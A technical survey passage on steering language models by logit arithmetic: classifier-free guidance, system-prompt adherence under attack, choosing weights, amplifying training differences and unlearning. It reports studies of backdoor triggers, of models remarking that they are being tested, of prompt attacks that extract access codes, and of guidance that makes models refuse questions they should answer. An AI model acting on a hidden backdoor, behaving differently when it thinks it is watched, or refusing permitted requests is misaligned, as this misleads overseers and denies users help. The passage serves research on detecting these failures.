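Frontier models have also had extensive post-training, whereas most of these experiments steered models that had none. Gains were smaller when the target had already been post-trained. ThinkLogit raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 53.8% to 55.8% on AMC23. When the target was a 32B model that already reasoned at length, a small pair trained by reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score from 45.8% to 47.5%, or four more correct answers out of 240.

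## Does contrasting two prompts make a model follow its instructions better?

Unlike proxy-tuning, which needs a small model that already has the desired training, guidance needs only the target model and a second prompt. It runs the model once with an instruction and once without it, then amplifies the difference between the two sets of logits.

### One model, two prompts

The technique comes from image generation, where its full name is classifier-free guidance. Earlier image generators used a separate classifier to steer an unfinished image towards its description. Classifier-free guidance compares the generator's own predictions with and without the description instead. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied this to language models. If P(v) is the probability of token v without the instruction and P(v | instruction) its probability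 with it, then

log S(v) = log P(v) + γ × (log P(v | instruction) − log P(v)) + constant.

At γ = 0 the instruction has no influence. At γ = 1 the two log P(v) terms cancel, which leaves ordinary prompting. Rearranging gives

S(v) ∝ P(v | instruction) × (P(v | instruction) / P(v))^(γ − 1).

This is logit arithmetic with the instructed run as both target and expert, the uninstructed run as anti-expert, and α = γ − 1.

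Suppose a model can begin its reply with "The" or "Wow", and an instruction to sound enthusiastic raises the probability of "Wow" from 1% to 10%. With ordinary prompting, the model still begins with "The" nine times out of ten. Guidance raises the probability of "Wow" to 27% at γ = 1.5, 55% at γ = 2 and 93% at γ = 3.

The anti-expert run can also use a negative prompt, which describes what the user wants to avoid. *PromptCD* (2026), for example, pairs an instruction that encourages a behaviour with one that discourages it.

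### The 2023 results

Sanchez and colleagues first tested guidance on short questions and sentence completions, using 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families. The table gives accuracy for two of these models at γ = 1 and γ = 1.5.

| Test | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 73.6 → 81.3 | 79.1 → 84.0 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 66.3 → 75.4 | 95.1 → 96.6 |
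| Easier school science (ARC-easy) | 52.5 → 58.9 | 79.7 → 84.2 |
| Harder school science (ARC-challenge) | 41.5 → 43.9 | 55.6 → 59.0 |
| Choosing an ending (HellaSwag) | 73.0 → 76.9 | 84.1 → 86.3 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 77.4 → 79.8 | 82.3 → 82.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 73.1 → 71.8 | 84.8 → 83.0 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 56.0 → 52.7 | 73.3 → 71.8 |
| Working out what a word refers to (WinoGrande) | 67.1 → 65.5 | 77.4 → 76.1 |

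The paper calls the gains consistent except on ARC-challenge and WinoGrande, but BoolQ and TriviaQA also got worse at all four LLaMA sizes. WinoGrande got worse for all 15 models, and the researchers don't know why. The large gain on LAMBADA makes sense because the last word of each passage is hard to guess without the rest, and guidance favours words that the passage makes more likely.

Guidance roughly doubles the computation, so it was also compared with using a model twice as large. The two options did not differ significantly on five of the nine tests, and each did better on two of the other four.

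On longer outputs, increasing the guidance soon made results worse. When two models worked through school mathematics problems step by step, mild guidance produced more validly formatted answers and more correct ones. Strong guidance kept the format valid but made the reasoning worse. On HumanEval's programming problems, a 350-million-parameter model solved 11.0% at the first attempt with ordinary prompting, 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and 8.6% at γ = 2. With 100 attempts at each problem, even γ = 1.1 lowered the share solved, from 22.0% to 20.1%. The model no longer solved some problems that it had occasionally solved with ordinary prompting.

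Guidance reduced the average entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of variety, from 5.4 to 4.7, close to that of an instruction-tuned version of the same model. But the guided and instruction-tuned models favoured largely different words, so guidance did not simply reproduce the effect of instruction tuning.

The test closest to everyday use used the chatbot GPT4All. The negative prompt was its default instruction, and the positive prompt was an edited version that asked, for example, for a sad response. At a guidance strength of γ = 3, people judged that the guided reply followed the instruction better 75% of the time, and they found it just as relevant to the user's question. Relevance declined from γ = 4 onward. The evidence is modest because the 611 votes were spread across six strengths.

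### When users push against the system prompt

A system prompt is the text in which a developer sets a chat model's role and rules before the user writes anything. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied how well models follow these rules when users' messages conflict with or distract from them. The real system prompts they collected contained 5.1 rules on average. In a stress test based on an adventure game, the pass rates of models including GPT-4o and o3-mini approached zero as the number of rules rose to 20.

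They used five tests to compare ways of improving this.

- The handwritten test has 239 cases in which a user's request either fits or conflicts with a realistic system prompt.
- The distractor test fills the conversation with up to 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation.
- S-RuLES asks the model to keep to the rules of simple games and security tasks.
- TensorTrust uses attacks that people wrote to extract an access code or get past it.
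- S-IFEval puts checkable requirements, such as an output format, in the system prompt.

For the anti-expert run, the team removed the whole system prompt or, in some S-RuLES runs, only the rules. They also added a plausibility cut-off, which excluded tokens less than a tenth as probable as the most likely one. For each test, the table gives pass rates at the best of ten strengths between γ = 1.1 and γ = 2, both for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and for a version the team fine-tuned.

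| Test | Ordinary prompting | Guidance | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 51.9% | 57.7% | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| Distractors | 63.3% | 78.8% | 81.3% | 83.9% |
| S-RuLES | 62.3% | 64.0% | 85.3% | 86.6% |
| TensorTrust | 55.4% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
| S-IFEval | 66.6% | 77.2% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

Choosing the best strength for each test overstates the benefit of guidance, but the gains on distractors and S-IFEval were at least eight points at every strength from γ = 1.2 upwards. On the other three tests, the confidence intervals with and without guidance overlap. The S-RuLES gain looks much larger in the paper's main results table, which lists 54.9% for the original model. The baseline in the guidance experiments, at γ = 1, was already 62.3%, so most of the apparent gain came from something else in the set-up.

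Fine-tuning worked better than guidance on all five tests. It used about 150,000 example conversations, followed by DPO on about 30,000 pairs of better and worse replies. Both stages mattered, since the first alone cut the pass rate on distractors from 61.9% to 29.2%, and DPO alone cut it on TensorTrust from 55.5% to 46.9%. Guidance can therefore beat fine-tuning that leaves out a stage. Adding guidance after both stages added only one to three points, all within the margin of error.

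Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance amplifies the model's existing mechanisms for obeying the system prompt, which would explain the pattern. Distracting examples appear in both runs, so the subtraction can cancel much of their influence. But if an attack makes the model ignore a rule completely, the two runs give nearly the same probabilities, so guidance has little difference to amplify.

### Newer tests and negative prompts

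Guidance is still not widely used to run language models, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026). *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using "You are a helpful assistant" as the default negative prompt. At α = 1 (γ = 2), all five followed formatting instructions more accurately, by about three points on average. At α = 2, four of the five did worse than with ordinary prompting.

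The method also raised accuracy on prompts that people had worded badly. One model's accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% across five versions of the same formatting instructions. With the method at α = 1, it ranged from 65.0% to 68.6%, and the version that had scored lowest now scored highest.

Raising the contrast weight, α, helped with instructions that go against a model's training to be helpful. Qwen-2.5-14B answered 91% of mathematics questions correctly when prompted to imitate a weak student, but this fell to 31.5% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 2. Its accuracy when imitating a strong student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5% at α = 2.

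In another test, models had to answer questions within a given field and refuse all others. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with two negative prompts. The second described an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of its role.

| Setting | Accepts questions in its field | Refuses other questions | Refuses disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
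| α = 2, default negative prompt | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% |
| α = 2, overly helpful negative prompt | 97.1% | 55.3% | 3.5% |

With the default negative prompt, the model refused more than half of the questions it should have answered. The paper describes acceptance as stable, but its figures show that it fell for all five models. The more specific negative prompt largely solved this problem, because the difference then reflected answering out-of-scope questions more than general helpfulness. However, it did little to make the model refuse disguised questions, and the other four models refused them less often than with ordinary prompting. The choice of negative prompt can therefore matter as much as the weight.

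*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) combines guidance with a small trained component that scores how well each candidate token fits the system prompt. On a test scored from 1 to 5, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 3.25 with ordinary prompting, 3.68 with guidance alone, 3.43 with the trained scores alone and 3.95 with both. When conflicts ran over several turns of conversation, the model still obeyed the system prompt only 25.0% of the time with the combined method, up from 6.5% with ordinary prompting. OPAD, an earlier method that also contrasts runs with and without the instruction, reached only 6.1%, which suggests that the trained scores were important to the gain.

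### Guidance weighted by reward

Sometimes a user wants a trade-off between several properties of the finished text, rather than obedience to one instruction. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, start with a model trained to write sequences with any requested set of properties, y. A reward function r(y) scores each set. At every step, the model runs once without a request and once for each of several sampled sets, and the method combines the differences:

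steered logit(v) = log P(v) + γ × average of [A(y) × (log P(v | y) − log P(v))],

where A(y) is the reward in standard deviations above or below the sample average. High-reward sets therefore act as experts and low-reward sets as anti-experts.

The aim is to approximate a distribution proportional to P(v) × Q(v)^γ. Here Q(v) is the expected reward if the model writes v now and then continues without steering. This is roughly one step of policy improvement, a standard idea in reinforcement learning, since it improves the current choice on the assumption that later choices stay as they were. By Bayes' rule,

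Q(v) = Σ r(y) × P(y | text so far) × P(v | y) / P(v).

The exact adjustment is the logarithm of this weighted average of ratios. Reward-weighted guidance instead averages the logarithms of the ratios, because a language model's logits supply those. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average when the weights are positive and add up to one. The gap grows as the ratios become more unequal.

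Suppose the text can end in two ways that are equally likely and equally good. One token leaves the odds even, so both its ratios are 1. Another makes the first ending 95% likely, so its ratios are 1.9 and 0.1. The expected reward is the same for both tokens, but averaging the logarithms multiplies the second token's weight by only √(1.9 × 0.1), or about 0.44. The method therefore underestimates tokens that make one ending much more likely. In practice A(y) can be negative, which the inequality doesn't cover, so this explains the tendency but doesn't bound the error.

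This problem disappears for a single yes-or-no property, such as whether the text follows an instruction, because there is only one ratio. Peysakhovich and Berman tested the general method on designing molecules written as strings, not on following instructions. Over 24 reward functions, it achieved rewards similar to those from many steps of reinforcement learning, without reducing variety. When the best set of properties was known in advance, simply requesting it usually worked better.

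### What carries over from theory about images

Most theory about guidance concerns diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps. The formula suggests that the finished images follow what researchers call the tilted distribution,

P(image | description)^γ × P(image)^(1 − γ), renormalised.

Samplers that use guidance generally don't produce the tilted distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) showed this for two standard samplers in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*. Guidance alternates between removing noise and sharpening the result. *What does guidance do?* (2024) explains that guidance tilts the noisy distributions, which gives a different result from adding noise to the tilted distribution.

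That explanation doesn't apply to language models that write one token at a time, because they have no noise to remove. A closer parallel is masked diffusion, which starts with blanks and fills them in any order. He, Rojas and Tao (2025) proved in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* that guidance gives exactly the tilted distribution for one token but not, in general, for two. For two tokens, the error is a factor proportional to 1/c + 1/d, where c is the normaliser for the second token given the first, and d is the normaliser for the first given the second. A left-to-right model has only the 1/c term, the same token-level normalisation that makes token-by-token sampling differ from whole-text sampling.

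He and colleagues also showed how strong guidance reduces the variety of outputs. If the overall distribution is a mixture of several classes, guidance towards one class removes outputs that class shares with the others. At very high strengths, only outputs unique to the class remain. Similarly, strong guidance towards an instruction to write like a pirate would suppress the ordinary words that pirates also use.

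Their mixture assumption limits the ratio between an output's probability within a class and its probability in the whole mixture. If the class makes up 10% of the mixture, the ratio can't exceed 10. A language model's probabilities without an instruction are not an average of its probabilities under all possible instructions, so this limit doesn't apply. When Sanchez and colleagues ranked tokens by how much the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France" raised their log-probability, "dragon" was often at or near the top, but so were fragments such as "ukong" and "rium".

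Results on mode collapse, the loss of variety in which outputs gather around a few typical examples, carry over least to text. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simplified case in which images matching a description form several clusters and images in general form one broad cloud. Guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish each cluster. It also draws images towards the image the model would make from zero noise, but only up to a limit. Tests on large image generators showed both effects. Text written token by token has no zero-noise starting point. It also has no such limit, because the token with the highest ratio can take nearly all the probability.

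## How far can the weight be raised before behaviour stops being predictable?

At a single step, the log-odds between any two tokens change linearly with the weight α, but the rate at which finished texts show a given behaviour need not change linearly. As α rises, the text can improve for a while and then suddenly get much worse.

### One token and a hundred tokens

The reply in the earlier example, which can begin with "thanks", "idiot" or "well", could also begin with a stray fragment of code. The target gives the fragment a probability of 0.0005, the expert 0.0002 and the anti-expert 0.00001. The expert's probability is lower than the target's, but it is 20 times the anti-expert's. This ratio of expert to anti-expert is ten times the ratio for "thanks".

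| α | Odds of the fragment against "thanks" | Probability of the fragment | At least one in 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.05% | 5% |
| 1 | 1 to 100 | 0.7% | 52% |
| 2 | 1 to 10 | 7.5% | >99.9% |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 46% | >99.9% |
| 4 | 10 to 1 | 90% | >99.9% |

The odds grow tenfold with every unit of α. The probability grows about 15-fold at first, then tenfold, sixfold and twofold, because it also depends on how the other tokens' logits change and can't exceed 100%.

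The last column assumes that a similar fragment is available at each of 100 positions. At α = 1 a fragment is still very unlikely to be chosen at any single position, but half the texts contain one, and at α = 2 nearly all do. A fragment can also lead to further errors, because all three models are then continuing a text unlike those they were trained on.

The value of α means little on its own, because the formula uses α only as a multiplier of the logit difference. If longer fine-tuning doubled every entry in that difference, halving α would produce the same probabilities as before.

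### What the plausibility cut-off can and can't fix

The usual protection against stray tokens comes from *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). The method uses a large model as the expert and a small one from the same family as the anti-expert, and picks the token with the largest logit difference. In one example about Barack Obama's birth, that token was "NetMessage". The large model gave it a probability of only 3 in a billion, but that was tens of thousands of times higher than the small model's probability.

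The cut-off keeps a token v only if

P(v) ≥ 0.1 × (the highest probability of any token),

where P is the large model's own distribution. When the method has a separate target, P is the target's distribution. In the example above, "thanks" has a probability of 0.5, so the threshold is 0.05 and the code fragment disappears at every α.

The rule also prevents the opposite mistake, scoring a good continuation too low. Li and colleagues point out that both models give the ending of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99 after "unic". The logit difference is therefore close to zero, lower than for some bad continuations, but the rule leaves the correct ending as the only candidate.

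But the cut-off applies to each token separately, so a passage can still become very improbable overall. At a high α, the method can keep choosing tokens that are only a tenth as probable as the target model's most probable token. Ten such choices in a row can make a passage ten billion times less probable than the top tokens at those steps. The cut-off can also block the change the user wants. If the target model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 2% and its top token 60%, the refusal falls below the 6% threshold and is excluded at every α.

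Nor does the cut-off help when the logit difference favours the wrong token among plausible ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, studied this in models that describe images, where contrastive decoding is a popular way to stop a model from mentioning objects that aren't in the picture. They compared a present object A with an absent object B. Steering changes the gap between their logits by

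α × (difference for A − difference for B).

If the bracket is negative, steering favours the absent object, and raising α makes the mistake worse. On questions about 2,000 photographs, some methods mostly pushed towards the right object, while others made strong corrections but also more errors. This helps explain why a higher α improved some methods and degraded others.

The cut-off changes the text even without steering, so it can make the contrast look more or less effective than it is. *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024) gives a direct comparison, counting how many image captions mentioned at least one absent object.

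| Method | With the cut-off | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | – | 51.3% |
| ICD (contrasts two instructions) | 48.7% | 52.2% |
| VCD (contrasts clear and distorted images) | 48.0% | 51.9% |
| SID (the paper's own method) | 45.0% | 46.5% |

Without the cut-off, two of the three methods did slightly worse than ordinary sampling. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) attributes such results to the cut-off, which often leaves so few candidates that sampling becomes nearly the same as always picking the most likely token. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) supports this with a test that used the cut-off without contrast. As the threshold rose, the sampled text became more like text made from the most likely tokens. A fair test of steering therefore needs a comparison at α = 0 with the cut-off on.

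A cut-off matters less when no anti-expert is subtracted, because the formula never divides by a tiny probability. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) looks for rare failures by adding a model's log-probabilities under a special prompt to its ordinary ones. It also forbids tokens below a fixed probability, but removing that rule changed the average token probability by no more than a point.

### When fluency collapses

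Besides producing stray tokens, a high weight can make words that suit the desired behaviour crowd out the ordinary words that hold a sentence together. *Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this "attribute collapse". Past some critical strength, fluency drops rapidly while the desired attribute remains strong.

Their example uses logit arithmetic to continue "The painting" with positive text. The positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and "of" 0.03, while the negative model gives them 0.01 and 0.05. The positive-to-negative ratios are 10 for "good" and 0.6 for "of", so each unit added to the weight α multiplies the odds of "good" against "of" by about 17. At a high enough weight, the text begins with the ungrammatical "The painting good".

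Zhong and colleagues reduce the imbalance by replacing each auxiliary probability p with −1/ln p, which keeps the tokens in the same order but brings their values closer together. The two ratios become 2 and about 0.85, so they differ by a factor of little more than 2 instead of 17. In their tests, perplexity then stayed within a stable range as the strength increased. The table shows results for controlling tone with GPT-2 Medium, with people rating fluency from 1 to 5.

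| Method | Intended tone | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 94.2% | 169.9 | 2.60 |
| DExperts | 94.7% | 52.0 | 3.02 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.8% | 26.7 | 3.96 |

The three methods produced the intended tone about equally often, so the loss of fluency depends both on how strong the control is and on how the logit difference is spread over the vocabulary.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DESTEIN*, likewise warn that fluency can fall rapidly once logit-based control reaches a threshold strength. They measured a perplexity of 74.4 for DExperts, compared with 27.3 for unsteered GPT-2 Large. In the original DExperts experiments, perplexity rose much less, from 25.5 to 32.4. Half the prompts in the later test were toxic, whereas the original ones were harmless. The auxiliary models probably disagree more after a toxic prompt, which would give the same α a larger effect. But the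 later paper reports only one setting for DExperts, so we can't tell from its results where the threshold lies.

### Amplifying a change to find rare behaviour

In 2025 the AI company Goodfire reported results that seem to contradict these warnings. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* deliberately exaggerates what training did to a model, to reveal side effects that would otherwise be too rare to notice:

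amplified logits = logits after training + α × (logits after training − logits before training).

The trained model is both target and expert, and its earlier version is the anti-expert. The method later became known as logit difference amplification. Goodfire tried it on three problems.

| Case | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after training on medical advice, 5% of it bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
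| Hidden "backdoor" response without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Compliance with a harmful request, 5% of the way through training | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

In the medical case, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and then asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. The harmful answers came from a general change in behaviour, not from repeating medical advice. In the backdoor case, the model was trained to write a hostile phrase whenever its prompt contained a secret marker. Training also raised the phrase's logits slightly in ordinary conversations, enough for amplification to expose it.

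The third case tests prediction as well as detection. The model was OLMo 2 1B, trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. At the end of training, it complied with the request in 1 of 100 attempts. If its logits had changed at a steady rate, amplifying the change from the first 5% of training at α = 19 would have reproduced the finished model. Goodfire used α = 20 and got a rate of 1 in 25, about four times the final rate, so amplification correctly predicted the direction of the change but overestimated its size.

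Goodfire describes the amplified answers as "notably coherent", and the published samples are mostly readable, though the paper doesn't measure fluency systematically. This is compatible with the collapse that Zhong and colleagues found. Goodfire adjusted α to the size of each logit difference, so a usable value could be 0.3 in one experiment and 20 in another. It adds that 20 would be too high later in training, when the difference has grown. In the DExperts experiments, by contrast, the auxiliary models were trained on sharply contrasting texts, which probably made their logits differ widely at many tokens.

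Amplification also gave readable text on a much larger model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from 2025, compares that model with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. At α = −1 the formula gives exactly the predecessor, at α = 0 the new model, and at α = 1 an exaggerated version of the change between them. In artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, Sonnet 4.5's answers included remarks about being tested more often than its predecessor's did. The amplified version's answers included them more often still, and often earlier. The amplified version was also blunter, sometimes opening its reply to a mistaken user by offering "a reality check". Anthropic thinks this probably came from training against flattery, carried too far. A higher weight can therefore exaggerate other changes even when the text stays coherent and one trend continues as expected.

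Goodfire presents the method as a way to find behaviours, not to measure their frequency, which it would overestimate. There is no simple way to convert the steered frequency into the ordinary one. Skapars and Manino counted how many ordinary samples it took for the best to match one steered sample's score. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, the number ranged from 11 to 898. Two combinations had similar gaps between ordinary and steered scores, yet one needed 63 samples and the other 898. The high-scoring texts from ordinary sampling also differed from those that steering produced.

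### Working back from common failures to rare ones

Measuring a rare failure directly takes many attempts. A failure that happens once in 100,000 attempts will usually not appear in 10,000. Two methods from 2026 instead measure the failure at a weight where it is common, then use the result to estimate its rate at a weight where it is rare.

Logit path extrapolation mixes a model's logits with those of a less safe version. It counts failures at several mixing weights, plots the logarithm of the failure rate against the weight, and extends a straight line through the points to estimate the original model's failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents a related method that requires labelled samples at only one weight.

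In their main example, Qwen3-8B completes a function that checks whether two secret codes match. The secure answer uses a comparison that always takes the same time. The model fails if it uses a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Fine-tuning had made this failure rarer. The researchers used the original model as both target and expert, and the fine-tuned model as anti-expert. Setting α to 0 therefore gives the original model, setting it to −1 gives the fine-tuned one, and raising it above 0 goes beyond the original in the unsafe direction.

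The logarithm of the failure rate rose almost in a straight line over part of the range, then flattened as the rate approached 100%, as it must, because a probability can't exceed 1. The straight stretch is plausible when one or two tokens decide whether an answer fails, but the formula doesn't guarantee it for whole texts.

Reichherzer and colleagues measure D, the KL divergence of the steered model from the original over whole answers, to find the straight stretch without checking any answers. Computing D takes only the probabilities that the method already has. D is also a better measure of steering strength than α. When the researchers compared six fine-tuned versions of the same model on the same task, failure rates rose with α at very different speeds, but the six curves nearly coincided when plotted against D, over a range in which failure rates changed by a factor of about 10,000.

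There is a reason to expect some connection. Suppose steering changed only how often failures happen, and not which failures or successes the model writes. If the original failure rate is q, moving it to 100% would then take a KL divergence of exactly −ln q. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 9.2 nats. In reality steering also changes which failing answers appear, and at a failure rate of 100% this adds a further term:

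D_max = −ln q + (the KL divergence among failing answers).

We can't determine q from the maximum of D because of the extra term. ALE uses D only to choose the weight at which to measure. It scans a range of weights with unlabelled samples, converts D into a rough failure curve, and picks the highest weight on a nearly straight part of that curve. In the main example, that weight was α = 4.5.

It then draws 1,024 answers at that weight and checks each one. The share that fail gives a point on the line, and the slope comes from the failing answers themselves. Let d(v) be the logit difference for token v. For each failing answer, compute

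G = Σ (d(chosen token) − average d at that step),

where the sum runs over the answer's tokens and the average uses the steered probabilities. G is the rate at which the answer's log-probability changes as α rises. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm equals the average of G over the failures. Suppose 12% of answers fail at α = 4 and the average G is 1.5. The estimate is 0.12 × e^(−6), or 3 in 10,000, for the original model, and 0.12 × e^(−7.5), or 7 in 100,000, for the fine-tuned one.

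### How good the estimates are, and why some miss

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 of these estimates with direct counts from far larger samples. The estimates were typically close to the counts, with no strong tendency to be too high or too low, and 37 were within a factor of three. Some of the failures occurred fewer than 10 times in 100,000. With the same amount of labelling, a line fitted through four weights, as in logit path extrapolation, had a median error of a factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE.

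Two of the 29 estimates for single expressions were off by more than a factor of three, as were two of the other 12, which were for complete functions from a security benchmark.

One of the function estimates was about eight times too low. The task was to convert a file to another format without running malicious code hidden in it. Fine-tuning had taught the model to use a safe file loader. The direct count found 8 failures in 100,000 answers. All 8 used the safe loader but didn't handle the resulting error as the test required. Amplification reverses what fine-tuning changed, so it would mainly bring back the unsafe loader. Only one of the 8 failing programs also appeared among the amplified failures.

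An earlier checkpoint from the same training run had 5 counted failures in 50,000, and the estimate nearly matched that rate. But none of its failing programs appeared under amplification either, so the agreement may be partly luck. Between the two checkpoints, the estimate fell about ninefold while the counted rate barely changed. That would make sense if training was still eliminating one kind of failure but not the other.

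The other function estimate, for the original model, was five times too high, and the error came from the line. ALE had found no straight stretch, so it used a fallback rule, which chose a weight where 30% of answers failed. From that weight to the original model, the true failure rate fell 77-fold, but the line predicted only a 15-fold fall. From the original model to the fine-tuned model, the true rate fell 33-fold, but the line predicted a 125-fold fall. The two errors partly cancelled, so the estimate for the fine-tuned model was only 1.3 times too high even though the response was not a straight line.

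The 41 exclude another pair of models, for which ALE gave no estimate because 68% of the answers failed at the chosen weight, above its limit of 50%. Without that limit, its two estimates would have been 10.8 and 71 times too high. The researchers added the limit after seeing this pair's direct counts. The limit is sensible, but counting the two estimates as misses would change the result from 37 of 41 to 37 of 43.

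In another test, accuracy dropped sharply near the bend. For 35 targets, the researchers took measurements at weights below and above the one ALE had chosen. Two units lower, four targets had too few failures for an estimate, but 29 of the other 31 estimates were within a factor of three. One unit higher, every target had an estimate, but only 6 of the 35 were within a factor of three.

ALE can also reweight the failures it has sampled, counting each one according to how likely the original or fine-tuned model is to write it. This doesn't depend on a straight-line trend, and it worked well for single expressions. For functions, the estimates were sometimes off by a factor of more than 20, because reweighting can't account for kinds of failure that never appear in the sample.

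All this evidence comes from one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The 41 targets also exclude any failure that direct sampling found fewer than five times. The method works from a high weight back to a lower one. Someone steering a model usually goes the other way, from weights they have tested to a higher one they haven't, and the curve bends in that direction.

### Choosing a weight

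No value of α is safe for every pair of models, so a user has to check the logit difference before choosing one. They can take examples where the right next token is known and measure how often the difference favours it over a plausible wrong one. If the difference favours the wrong token in a fifth of cases, raising α will make those cases worse while improving the rest. A better pair of models or prompts would then help more than any change of α.

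The next step is to find the useful range by measuring KL divergence. For small weights, the divergence at one step is about α²/2 times the variance of the logit difference, so doubling α roughly quadruples it. At larger weights, the divergence levels off. ALE's automatic search draws 64 unlabelled samples at each of nine weights, doubling from 1/8 to 32. It marks the first weight where the divergence for a whole answer exceeds 0.3 nats and the next doubling of α less than doubles it. That weight was 1 for some coding tasks and 16 for another. These limits suit short code, but longer answers accumulate more divergence, so a user would need to compare answers of similar length and set limits for their own task.

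Within that range, the user can generate complete texts at several weights and measure both the intended behaviour and the quality. Skapars and Manino first discarded any setting whose text was clearly less probable under the unsteered model than a baseline's text. From the remaining settings, they chose the one that produced the intended behaviour most strongly, using scenarios that were not in the final test. Someone should also read the samples, because probability alone isn't enough to judge quality. Skapars and Manino's steered text was more probable on average than ordinary samples, probably because adding two similar distributions favours tokens that are already likely.

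Protein language models generate sequences of amino acids instead of words. In *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026) steered such models away from versions trained on toxic proteins. Predicted toxicity fell in all four animal groups they tested. It was lowest at a weight of 1.0 for arthropods and for snails and their relatives, 0.8 for lizards and snakes, and 0.7 for arachnids.

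For lizards and snakes, the steered proteins were slightly more similar overall to natural ones, but the confidence score for their predicted folded shapes fell by 7 points on average. The score varied widely between proteins, but the decline began at moderate weights and worsened at higher ones. For arthropods, the score stayed stable or improved. Fernández Burda and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the weight separately for each group. The same precaution makes sense for text, where a weight tuned on one topic or kind of prompt may be too high for another.

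## Can subtraction make a model act as if it had never learned something?

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data, such as a copyrighted novel or one person's records, whereas proxy-tuning and guidance strengthen a behaviour. The data to remove is called the forget set, and the data whose influence should stay is called the retain set. Training a new model from scratch on only the retain set would remove the forget set's influence, but retraining a large model for every request is too expensive. Unlearning methods therefore try to make the existing model behave like the retrained one.

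Making a model act as if it had never learned something is a stricter aim than making it refuse or answer wrongly. A model that was never trained on text about a certain novelist from Seoul can still guess that she writes in Korean, and it will often be right. An unlearned model should therefore give each true answer the same probability as a model that had never learned about the subject.

The obvious approach, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the forget set less likely. But most of the words in a book have little to do with its plot. If the model learns not to predict "Harry" after "Hello. My name is", it may just forget how people introduce themselves. There is also no limit to how unlikely the text can become. In one example, a model that had to forget Isaac Newton answered a question about his birth by repeating "Christmas" over and over. It helps to replace the old predictions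 with others, ideally the ones that a model without the data would have made. Logit arithmetic offers a way to estimate them.

### The Harry Potter experiment

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter novels. They had no version of the model that knew less about the books, so they made one that knew more. They trained it further on the novels and on synthetic discussions of them, which gave a "reinforced" model that brings up Ron and Hermione even when the prompt is only "His best friends were". If a token's logit is higher in the reinforced model, the token is probably specific to the books, so the method lowers it:

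generic logits = original logits − α × ReLU(reinforced logits − original logits).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the method never raises a logit. Without ReLU, the method would be ordinary logit arithmetic, with the original model as both target and expert and the reinforced model as anti-expert, but including ReLU worked better in practice.

Eldan and Russinovich describe two cases where the subtraction fails. In the first, Harry sets off to find one of his friends. The original model ranks "Ron" above "Hermione", but the reinforced model has learned the scene better and ranks "Hermione" above "Ron". Suppose the original model gives "Ron" 50%, "Hermione" 40% and "help" 10%, and the reinforced model gives them 40%, 58% and 2%. The subtraction lowers only the logit for "Hermione", because only that word became more likely in the reinforced model. With log-probabilities as the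 logits and α = 5, the value used in the experiment, the probability of "Ron" rises from 50% to 75%.

The second failure occurs when the original model is already almost certain of the next words, so the method works worst on the parts of the books the model knows best. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", for example, the model gives nearly all the probability to the two names. Further training can hardly raise that probability, so there is almost no difference to subtract.

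On its own, the subtraction reduced the model's familiarity with the books only partly and had no effect on basic prompts such as the one about best friends. The full method adds a second source of generic predictions:

1. GPT-4 lists names and phrases that are peculiar to the books and suggests ordinary replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". This produced about 1,500 pairs.
2. The original model reads each passage with the replacements in place and predicts every next token.
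3. The formula lowers these predictions wherever the reinforced model's logits are higher, and the token with the highest remaining logit becomes the label for that position.
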